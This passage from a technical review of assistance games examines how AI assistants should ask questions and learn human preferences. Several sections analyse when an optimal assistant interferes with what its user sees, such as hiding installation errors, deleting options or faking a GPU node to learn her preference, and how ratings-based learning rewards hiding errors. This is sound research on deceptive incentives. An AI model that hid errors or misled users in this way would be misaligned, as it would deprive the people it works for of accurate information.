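where V is the highest return it can expect from state s with belief b. A question costs time and leaves the room as it was, but the answer changes b. The answer models of the earlier sections are therefore the part of π_H that describes how she responds to questions.

Her other actions change b too. If the robot doesn't know whether she wants coffee or tea and she takes down the teapot, it no longer needs to ask. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, treats even how people leave a room as evidence of their preferences, since they have already arranged it to suit themselves.

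### What a separate questioning phase misses

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah contrasts this approach with a system that has separate modules for working out what people want and acting on the result. He and his colleagues argued for a single model that does both in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as showing that such an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning algorithms.

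A constructed example shows where the advantage can come from. The human wants coffee or tea, and the robot considers them equally likely. The reward is 10 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and each minute she waits subtracts 1. Boiling water takes three minutes and making the drink takes one more. She is on the phone for the next three minutes, and asking her afterwards subtracts 0.5.

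| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Boil water and guess | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Wait, ask, then boil water and make the drink | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 |
| Boil water during the call, ask, then make the drink | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 |

A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't use the best plan when some action is useful whatever the answer turns out to be. For example, if a person wants one of two drinks and boiling water is useful for both, a robot that expects an answer later can start boiling water before it learns which drink to make.

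The robot can also wait to ask until the answer matters. Suppose the fridge has a 20% chance of containing milk, and the robot thinks the human is equally likely to take milk or not. A wrong guess reduces the reward by 2, and asking reduces it by 0.5. If the robot asks before opening the fridge, it always loses 0.5. If it never asks, it loses 1 on average when there is milk, or 0.2 overall. If it looks in the fridge first and asks only if it finds milk, it loses 0.1 on average.

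The robot would not ask whether she likes lemon if there were no lemons in the house, even though the answer might provide a full bit of information. Lindner and colleagues had to build a score that gives no credit for such questions. In an assistance game, the robot doesn't ask them because they take time and don't improve anything it does. Nobody has to program the questioning separately either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information, share it and answer questions.

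The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fisac note that this is generally too slow to do while the robot is working. Finding the best pair of policies is even harder when the human and the robot each see only part of the state.

### When the robot restricts what she sees

A robot in an assistance game maximises the human's actual reward rather than her approval, so it gains nothing by merely appearing to do well. *AssistanceZero* (2025) lists removing incentives for deception among the advantages of these games. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an optimal robot might still keep information from the human.

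In a partially observable assistance game, each player receives observations instead of the full state. Learning from comparisons is a special case in which the human observes two trajectories and her only action is to choose one.

In their first example, a software assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average rises to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the full-view assistant described earlier, which hid them.

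Emmons and colleagues define what it means to show the human less so that they can state the general result. One kind of observation is more informative than another if a person who doesn't know the state could generate the second from the first, but not the first from the second. For example, a complete list is more informative than a shortened one, because anyone can delete entries from the complete list but nobody can restore them from the shortened list alone. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the state and the reward but give her a more informative observation.

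They call this interference rather than deception because it doesn't have to give her false beliefs. If she knows the robot's policy, she can still assign the right probability to each state, but she is less certain than she could have been.

Theorem 4.2 shows that if the robot has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Having no private information means that the human could work out everything the robot observes from her own observations. The proof starts with an optimal pair that interferes and replaces each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. The human can then garble the new observation in her head and act exactly as before, so the new pair does no worse.

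A robot with private information may have to interfere with what the user sees. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software. It can delete entries from the list but can't send a message. If there are two versions and only one is compatible, a user who sees the full list has to guess, so she succeeds half the time. If the assistant deletes the incompatible version, she always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues use ten versions, so the assistant can choose among 1,024 possible lists, and all but the full list interfere. The user doesn't have to know what the assistant is doing, because she can install any version left on the list.

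If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it could leave the list alone. When the robot has an unlimited channel to the human, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions (Theorem 4.5). The theorem assumes that messages are free and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice too, because real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood.

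### Why more information can seem to hurt

For a single decision-maker, free information never lowers the best expected return, because she can ignore it. The user with the shortened list seems to be an exception, since she does better after the assistant removes information.

The contradiction disappears once the comparison covers the assistant's whole policy. She loses information if she knows only that the assistant deleted an entry. But if she knows that it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. She no longer learns whether the incompatible versions were available, though she doesn't need to know that. So neither list is more informative than the other in the sense defined above.

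Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for policies too. A robot's policy interferes if, at some step, a different rule for choosing its action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given more information to a human who knew the rule. By Theorem 4.7, every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy doesn't interfere. The proof again relies on the human's ability to ignore information she doesn't need, so the theorem extends the single-agent rule to a team.

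This definition also covers actions that seem unrelated to what she sees. Suppose the robot knows that a door is locked and would lose nothing by trying the handle while she watches. If it doesn't try the handle, it has withheld information, because doing so would have shown her that the door is locked.

Interfering can also destroy information that only the human has. Emmons and colleagues study this in a shopping game where each product's value is the sum of two scores, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one score for each product, and the robot sees the other for some or all of them. The robot can hide products from her but can't tell her its scores.

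Suppose there are two products, the robot sees its score for each, and she always picks the visible product to which she gives the higher score. If the robot hides nothing, the chosen product is worth 1.17 on average. If it hides the product with its lower score, the average is still 1.17, because the choice still depends on only one party's scores. If they could pool their scores, the average would be 1.23.

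In simulations with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products lowered the reward when the robot had no private scores. The more private scores the robot could see, the more products it was worth hiding. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding all but one product, effectively making the choice for her.

### Restricting her view in order to learn

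The robot can also have a reason to interfere when the human is the one with private information. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two nodes (machines) on a shared cluster to run a job, and the assistant later has to pick a node for her. A node can specialise in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and she cares strongly about which type she gets. She also has a weaker preference between two brands of CPU.

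Suppose both nodes in the first choice are CPU nodes, one of each brand. Her favourite brand is worth 1 and the other 0. In the later choice, the right type is worth 10 and the wrong type 0. The assistant initially considers the two types equally likely to be her favourite, and it can make one of the CPU nodes look like a GPU node.

| What happens at the first choice | First job | Later job | Total |
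|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the true nodes and picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One node looks like a GPU node, and she picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true nodes but uses her pick as a code for her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true nodes, picks her favourite brand and states her favourite type | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If she picks what she likes best, the assistant learns nothing from the true nodes about the preference that matters later. It learns that preference by faking a preference query. This loses her half a point on average in the first job, because she no longer knows which brand she is choosing, but gains five points in the later one.

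Emmons and colleagues say that a human acts naively if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect how the state develops. They state in Proposition 5.2 that in some games every optimal pair includes either a human who doesn't act naively or a robot whose actions and policy both interfere. Letting the robot send messages to the human doesn't help, because the information has to go from her to the robot.

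If the human plays optimally, the assistant doesn't need to interfere, as the code in the table illustrates. She could pick the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, even though neither is a GPU node. Since the assistant has no private information here, Theorem 4.2 guarantees an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions. But the code requires her to agree on it with the assistant beforehand and to ignore which brand she likes, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

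Stating her preference is easier and avoids the half-point loss, because she doesn't need to use her choice of node to send a message. Theorem 5.3 generalises this: with unlimited channels in both directions, some optimal pair involves no interference of either kind, even though the human acts naively and takes what she sees at face value. The robot has no reason to fake queries when the human can communicate with it, and no reason to hide things when it can explain them to her. As before, the theorem ignores the time and effort of communicating. The assistant can just ask about a single decision, but Emmons and colleagues are concerned with cases where it makes so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

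This partly solves the problem of the misleading photo, which scored well because information gain ignored the harm of a false belief. An assistance-game robot counts that harm, but only if its model includes it. If the game ended with the second job and the user later bought GPU software because she thought the cluster had a GPU node, the assistant would leave out that purchase and count the false display as a loss of only half a point.

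### When only the human knows the state

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the opposite gap in knowledge, repeated over T rounds. In each round, the human sees a state θ, such as her current preference or whether the hall floor is freshly waxed, and acts. The robot sees her action but not θ, then acts itself. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The robot sees the size of the reward but not what its other actions would have produced. The human can work that out because she knows θ.

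Her actions have to serve as signals, but she and the robot may not start with a shared code. She could leave the hall light on to mean that the floor is waxed, or to mean that it's dry, and either would work. If both keep adapting, she may switch to a new code just as the robot has learned the old one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

Regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

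The best pair is chosen with hindsight, and α is the share of its reward that the players try to reach. The main theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average reward approaches about 0.57 per round as the number of rounds grows.

The human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, and she plays her part of the plan. Over T rounds, the algorithm changes the plan only about √T times. The robot keeps a separate learner for each action she might take, and each learner adapts when the best response changes. A learner that has to adapt to p changes loses up to about √(Tp), so with √T changes the total loss grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average loss per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

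If the human and the robot agree beforehand on a way to encode the robot's policies as sequences of human actions, the human can tell the robot each new plan instead of leaving the robot to discover it. Regret over T rounds then grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds.

With ten states, ten human actions and ten robot actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The algorithm avoids searching them all by choosing a robot response to each human action, and using the fact that each further response adds less when the human already has good options. Methods for problems with this structure can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

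These guarantees require a lot of the human, who has to follow the prescribed algorithm. They also assume that the robot sees the reward in every round, which is closer to having a user rate each interaction accurately than to inferring her reward from choices. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proves that its algorithm converges to optimal policies through repeated interaction even though the helper sees neither the objective nor its values.

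In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the sequence of states is fixed before play begins, so the robot's behaviour can't change what the human wants later. Each round is also self-contained. They leave open the cases where a single preference applies throughout a long task and where the robot also has private information, as the assistant with the CUDA list did.

### A human who is still learning what she likes

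The human may not know her own reward yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) models this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards she doesn't know. The robot sees which arms she chooses but not the rewards she receives, and it can step in to choose for her. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later review of the work, describes it as probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is learning about her rewards.

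The robot may mistake the human's early guesses for settled preferences. In a constructed example, she is choosing between two blends of tea. One makes a good cup 70% of the time and the other 50%, but neither she nor the robot knows which is which. She tries each once and then keeps ordering the one that tasted better, or picks one at random if they tasted the same. She has a 40% chance of settling on the worse blend.

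Suppose a robot assumes that a person already knows which of two blends she prefers and orders that one 90% of the time. After she orders the same blend ten times, the robot becomes almost certain that she prefers it. But it should be only 60% sure, because she based all ten orders on the same two cups. If the robot starts bringing her that blend automatically, she may never try the other one again, though she might have if left alone. A robot that knows she is still learning could occasionally bring her the other blend.

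Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help humans who learn in suboptimal ways, and that a robot that ignores their learning can fail to settle on the best arm. They also trained robots to assist several kinds of simulated learner. Assistance reduced regret for most of these learners when the robot had the right model of how they learned, but it could be worse than no assistance when the robot assumed they were choosing nearly optimally.

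### How much depends on the assumed human

The bandit result supports the general objection that a robot's best policy in an assistance game depends on the human policy its designers assume. An error in this assumption affects both how the robot interprets the human's actions and what it decides to show her.

Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a Boltzmann-rational human chooses between two options for a terminal command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a manual, which identifies the better option and gives the difference in value, or a summary, which only identifies the better option. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4.

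| Reliability of her choices | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3.86 | **3.93** |
| β = 0.5 | **3.71** | 3.52 |

When β = 1 and she has the manual, she makes the wrong choice 27% of the time if the difference is 1. With the summary, she always thinks the difference is 4, so she makes the wrong choice only 2% of the time. The optimal assistant therefore withholds the detail, even though neither player has private information. When β = 0.5, it should show her the manual, because the summary would cause too many mistakes when the difference is really 7.

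Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misinterpret a long manual, but the formula has no term for length. The summary does better only because of how Boltzmann-rational choices depend on differences in value. If real people don't choose this way, the calculation gives the robot no reason to withhold anything.

The robot's assumption can even prevent the human from correcting it. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a robot and a human who build a four-block shape together, either an L or another shape. They have already placed two blocks, and the human will place the third and the robot the fourth. The L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs a block at the side next.

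Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability for the other shape and assumes that she works as if she were alone. Someone building an L would then place her block at the side half the time, so seeing a block there raises the probability of the other shape only to 40%. The robot therefore completes an L whether she puts the block at the side or on top, and she can't get the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in this example, this happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however rational the robot assumes she is.

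In their solution, the robot assumes that the human chooses where to put her block to inform it. If she wanted an L, she would put the block on top, because that placement is unambiguous. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants the other shape. For a certain class of games, they prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies without the usual heavy planning.

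But a human who doesn't choose her actions to inform the robot may confuse it. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern. They reply that such a robot responds more to her actions, and so gives her more control over the result, whether or not its model is accurate. The table shows how often the robot completes the right shape if she wants an L 75% of the time.

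| Robot's assumption | She works as if alone | She chooses to inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| She works as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| She chooses to inform it | 62.5% | 100% |

A robot that expects people to choose blocks that inform it does worse with someone who works as if alone, because it misreads half of her attempts to build an L. Their reply is still right about control, since she can get either shape once she knows how the robot interprets her blocks. If the robot can't tell which kind of person it is working with, expecting to be informed gives the right shape more often only when more than a third of people choose their blocks to inform it.

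## Experiments with simulated humans

Researchers write the simulated human's reward themselves, so they can check whether the robot has learned it, which is hard to do with a real person. But they also write the rule that determines the simulated human's answers, so the experiment can't show that real people follow that rule.

### Training the installation assistants

Lang and colleagues trained assistants on the CUDA and NumPy examples, using a simulated user whose answers follow the belief-aware answer model. The learner received the exact probability of each answer, which is equivalent to seeing her answer every question infinitely many times. The CUDA example has eight possible trajectories, which makes 28 pairs to compare.

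The learner keeps one reward estimate for each state. Logistic regression adjusts these estimates until the choice probabilities they imply are as close as possible to the simulated human's. The full-view and belief-aware learners differ only in the answer model they use to calculate the implied probabilities. Value iteration then finds the best policy for the estimated rewards by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

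Lang and colleagues first checked whether full-view assistants go wrong where the theory predicts. They set p, the chance that an installation succeeds, to 0.5 and varied the user's belief and the penalty r. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold, h = 5 / (5 + r). In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory except in four cases, where the assistant chose the verbose installation although the theory predicted it would skip NumPy.

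The theory assumes that the learner can give any value to any trajectory, which a learner with one number per state can't always do. Some set of state rewards reproduces all the user's judgements in the CUDA example, but none does in the NumPy example. If the assistant tries to install NumPy before installing Python, the attempt fails, and the user rates it 1 below doing nothing. If the attempt fails after Python is installed, she rates it 1 + 5q below stopping, because she gives some credit for a silent installation to an assistant that stops. The learner has to use one number for both failures, so it penalises failing after Python less than she does. This favours attempting the installation, so it may explain the four exceptions.

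Lang and colleagues then compared full-view and belief-aware assistants in four settings, all with r = 1. The table shows the true average return of each behaviour.

| Setting | Full-view assistant | Belief-aware assistant | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hides errors: 3 | Hides errors: 3 | Logs errors: 3.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Tries CUDA, logs errors: −2.5 | Stops after the drivers: 1 | Stops after the drivers: 1 |
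| NumPy, p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | Stops after Python: 1 | Installs quietly: 3 | Installs quietly: 3 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 | Installs verbosely: 2.5 | Installs quietly: 3 | Installs quietly: 3 |

The belief-aware assistant found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the full-view assistant found it in none.

Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity in the CUDA example, where the user's answers don't determine separate returns for a success with error messages on and a success with them off. If the learner assigns a success with messages off a return more than 1 higher than a success with messages on, the assistant hides its errors.

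The second row has the same problem, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. Stopping produces the same log as hiding a failure. Their true returns are 1 and −5, but −2.6 and −4.6 would fit all the user's answers equally well. An assistant that learned those values would have tried to install CUDA with logging on, which has a return of −2.5. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy, so repeating the training would not have shown which results were due to luck.

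Users can rate the belief-aware assistant lower even when it does the right thing. In the second row, the suspicious user assigns a value of −4.4 to stopping and −2.5 to the full-view assistant's logged attempt, so a company that compared the two assistants by user ratings would choose the worse one.

Lang and colleagues also gave the belief-aware learner the user's exact belief, which no real assistant would have. In the last row, a small error in this belief would have spoiled the result. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means NumPy installed. If the assistant thought this figure was 13%, it would infer that NumPy is worth about 3.8 to her instead of 5, and would choose the verbose installation after all. In the third row, the assistant would install NumPy quietly whatever nonzero probability it assumed.

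### Teachers who differ in reliability

In earlier work, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues let the robot choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) simulates several Boltzmann-rational teachers who share one reward but differ in β and in the cost of asking them. At each step, the robot either acts or asks a teacher to compare two outcomes. In simulated problems about recommending research papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines, a robot that planned when and whom to ask did better than robots using simpler strategies.

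These teachers all judge the true outcomes but differ in how consistently they report what is better. A teacher who has seen less poses a different problem. Suppose one teacher is careful (β = 2) but watches the robot hand through the misleading camera, while another is careless (β = 0.5) but stands next to the table. The robot must determine whether the teachers value a real grasp at 2 and hovering at 0, or the reverse, and it assigns equal probability to each. It can ask either teacher to compare a grasp with a hover.

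| Teacher | Information gain if the robot considers only β | True information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, misleading camera | 0.87 bits | 0 |
| Careless, next to the table | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |

The robot would ask the careful teacher, but the two clips look identical to her, so she would have to guess. She would be the better choice for a question that compares grasping with clearly missing. No single β describes her, because what she can tell the robot depends on which facts determine the answer.

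### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Language models made it possible to simulate a user who replies in sentences. This suits a common problem with assistants, which is that people leave out something the assistant needs. Someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the conversation as an assistance game in which only the user knows what she means. Their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of information to decide whether to ask her. A language model carries out each step:

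1. It lists several things the user might mean, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and rescales the scores so that they sum to one.
2. It writes the answer it would give now and rates that answer under each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost, is the value of answering.
3. It proposes several questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, writes the answer it would then give and rates that. The weighted average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
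4. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise gives its answer.

Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3. An answer about the 1947 film is worth 1 if she meant that film and 0 otherwise, so answering now has a value of 0.7. If she would reply clearly to a question, and the exchange subtracts 0.1 from the value, asking has a value of 0.9, so REVOIR asks.

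The decision can change if she is able to correct a wrong answer. Answering then has the value

value now + P(correction) · (value after the correction − cost of the correction)

REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning, which gives 0.3 here. If a correction also reduces the reward by 0.1, answering has an expected value of 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.97. This is more than the 0.9 for asking first, so REVOIR answers and lets her correct it if needed.

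In the question-answering experiments, the cost of a message depends on its length. The user sets a limit on the number of words she is willing to read or write per message. The cost is zero up to that limit and then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

When REVOIR estimates the value of a question, it assumes that it will give its answer right after the reply. It can therefore miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, like the photo and the preference query in the letter example.

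### Results in the kitchen and in question answering

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot prepares food for a user with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk in her omelette or her drink served first. The score is the percentage of her preferences that the robot satisfies.

When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A policy that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas the fine-tuned policy could also ask while cooking.

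REVOIR with examples satisfied about 6 percentage points more preferences than a robot that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as this robot while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that keeping a separate probability for each preference also helped substantially, so the rule for when to ask is probably not the only reason for REVOIR's results.

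The second test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with their possible meanings. One language model played the user, and the same model, in a separate role, scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the assistant. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain, and ReAct lets the model reason in words before each step without calculating any values. REVOIR and REIGN each have two rows, one for the smallest word limit and one for the largest.

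| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions and corrections, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REIGN, 100 and 50 words | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, 400 and 200 words | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, 100 and 50 words | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400 and 200 words | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

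A model that paraphrased the reference answer scored 0.619, so there was little room to improve on answering directly. REVOIR's clearest benefit is that it asks fewer questions. REIGN kept asking while its uncertainty about the human's meaning was falling, even when the answer had stopped improving. The advantage over ReAct is smaller. Without corrections, REVOIR with a medium word limit asked 4.0 questions and scored 0.544, almost the same as ReAct. With corrections, it came close to ReAct's score with less than half as many interruptions.

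Once the user could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer questions at all seven word limits. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six limits and rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the smallest. The total rose for all the other interactive methods.

Larger models behaved differently from one another. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, REIGN and a method that asks until its uncertainty is low enough scored close to REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Longer reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini did not make ReAct better at deciding when to ask. Above the "low" reasoning setting, ReAct asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question it was given.

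When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed to reason, the answers it gave without asking questions scored higher than those of every interactive method with the same model. Asked about Santa, it named actors from five versions of the story. The scoring rules don't penalise length or extra meanings, as long as the answer stays on topic and includes the meaning the user intended. The comparison therefore leaves out the main drawback of listing everything, which is that the user has to read it.

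### Policies that learn when to ask

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both reading and replying. Their assistant can guess what the user means, answer for several meanings at once, or ask. Its prompt states the cost α of each question and the cost β of each word in the final answer (this β has nothing to do with the one in the sigmoid formula), and training rewards

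accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. One of their test questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose that a guess is right half the time, and that covering both teams takes 20 extra words. Leaving aside the words that every answer needs, a guess is worth 50. If α = 10 and β = 2, asking is worth 90 and covering both is worth 60. If α = 60 and β = 1, asking falls to 40 and covering both rises to 80. If α = 60 and β = 3, both are worth 40, so the assistant should guess.

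To learn this, the assistant holds many practice conversations, under different costs, with a second model that plays the user. Training only on the conversations with the highest rewards would teach it to guess, because some guesses are right. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward of each sequence of actions over all the meanings of a question. They pick the sequence with the highest average and train the assistant on the best conversations that follow that sequence. The trained assistant adapted to the stated costs, including values not used in training. Models that were only given the costs in a prompt did not adapt properly, even when they reasoned step by step first.

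*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models as its training signal. Several language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. A request counts as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45, so with five models, one answer that differs from the rest is enough. To choose a question, the method simulates the user's reply, has the models answer again and measures how far the entropy has fallen. Yang and colleagues then train one model on the resulting examples.

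Models can disagree because a request is unclear or because the facts are difficult, and asking the user helps only in the first case. They can also agree because they all make the same unstated assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and a third model decide when that judgment conflicts with the entropy. The entropy still doesn't distinguish disagreement that matters to the user from disagreement that doesn't. Under both Berant and colleagues' reward and REVOIR's calculation, a question counts as useful only if it leads to a better answer.

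A trained policy takes less computation to run. CLAIM needs many models to build its training data, but afterwards it needs only one model call per request. In the tests with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as ReAct.

But training can also teach the wrong thing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning method from ADAPT to CondAmbigQA, and without corrections the model scored about 0.45, below the 0.495 for answering directly. They suspect that the training favoured questions that made the wording of the reference answer more probable, even if they didn't help the assistant write a good answer. They also had few training examples.

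### What the simulated users know

CondAmbigQA gives its simulated user the true meaning of her question and background about it, and instructs her to make corrections as someone who knows exactly what she meant. In ADAPT, the simulated user answers from the true list of her preferences. Berant and colleagues also give their simulated user the correct interpretation. In all three, the user knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't, so these experiments test how well the assistant finds out. They provide little evidence about users who are wrong about what the assistant has done.

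Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a less helpful user, who had a 20% chance in each exchange of dismissing the question, for example by telling the assistant to go with its best guess. REVOIR still had the highest score with both Llama models when corrections weren't allowed. When the researchers raised that chance to as much as 90% with the smaller model, ReAct's answers became noticeably worse but REVOIR's didn't. However, an assistant can recognise and disregard this kind of reply, which it can't do with a confident reply from someone who is mistaken.

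REVOIR's reliance on corrections raises a similar problem, because a user can correct only the mistakes she notices. If she notices half of the wrong answers in the Santa example, answering first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.9, or about 0.84, so asking is better at 0.9. Answering first is better only if she notices at least three quarters of wrong answers.

A small check with people suggests that real users would object less often than the simulated one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed people recorded conversations, told them what the user had meant, and asked whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but rejected only 8 of the 18 that it had rejected. Six of the answers that only the people accepted looked satisfactory but conflicted with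 what the user had meant. An assistant that expects users to point out such errors would not get those corrections.

The simulated user in CondAmbigQA does have one gap in her knowledge. When she decides whether to accept an answer, her prompt contains what she meant and what the assistant replied, but not the correct answer. She can therefore accept a false answer to the right question, unless the model that plays her can tell that it is false. The final score reflects such errors, but CondAmbigQA doesn't report how often she makes them or test whether the assistant should allow for them.

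Berant and colleagues' second benchmark, PACIFIC, is designed to hide part of the state from the user. The assistant answers questions about financial reports and can read the relevant document and table, but the simulated user can't. She knows what she is asking but can't check the figure she gets. This resembles Lang and colleagues' user who rates a chatbot without seeing the web pages it consulted.

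Berant and colleagues hide the document from the simulated human so that she can't answer the question by herself. Her ignorance doesn't affect the training, because she doesn't judge the answer. She passes on what the assistant told her, and the program compares it with the correct figure. The researchers also discard practice conversations in which her final answer shares too few words with the assistant's reply, since this suggests she ignored it.

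PACIFIC would test the effects of the human's partial view if the reward came from a simulated user who rated each reply without seeing the document. She could rate a wrong figure stated with confidence as highly as the right one, and might rate a careful request for clarification lower than either. The researchers could then measure how far the assistant's accuracy drops when it learns from her ratings, and how much of the loss a belief-aware answer model recovers.

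## Studies with human participants

Researchers can't directly observe a real participant's reward, so some studies ask participants whether they like the robot's final behaviour. Others give participants a goal to pursue, so that researchers know what the robot should learn.

### Whether people can answer the questions

People should find questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues first checked this with simulated humans in four tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. In every task, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated humans picked the worse option less often. They made almost as few mistakes on random questions as on information gain's, which suggests that volume removal's questions are unusually hard, not that information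 gain's are unusually easy.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for an experiment with a real Fetch robot, a one-armed robot on wheels. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen which question. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

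Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, volume removal gave them significantly more pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of these simulations, each participant watched two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned with one of the methods. On average, they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

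Asking the person whether she can tell the options apart would also reveal the problem with the closed drawers, but not the one with the robot hand. Someone who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp would probably find it easy to compare that clip with a plain miss. Ratings of ease measure people's confidence in their answers, which is useful only if they understood what they saw.

### What a question tells the human about the robot

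The human also doesn't know what the robot has learned so far, and may try to work it out from the questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It knows that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. To learn about height, it might ask a person to choose between a low trajectory that stacks the dishes and a high one that leaves them scattered. The person may then think that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

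Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as a list z. It contains the average of each feature over the trajectories the robot currently considers best, and how much the feature varies among them. They assume that the human expects questions to resemble this list:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features in question Q. The human uses the last few questions to update her belief about z. The robot then picks the question with the highest

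information gain + λ · (the probability she would give to the true z)

where λ sets how much the robot cares about being understood.

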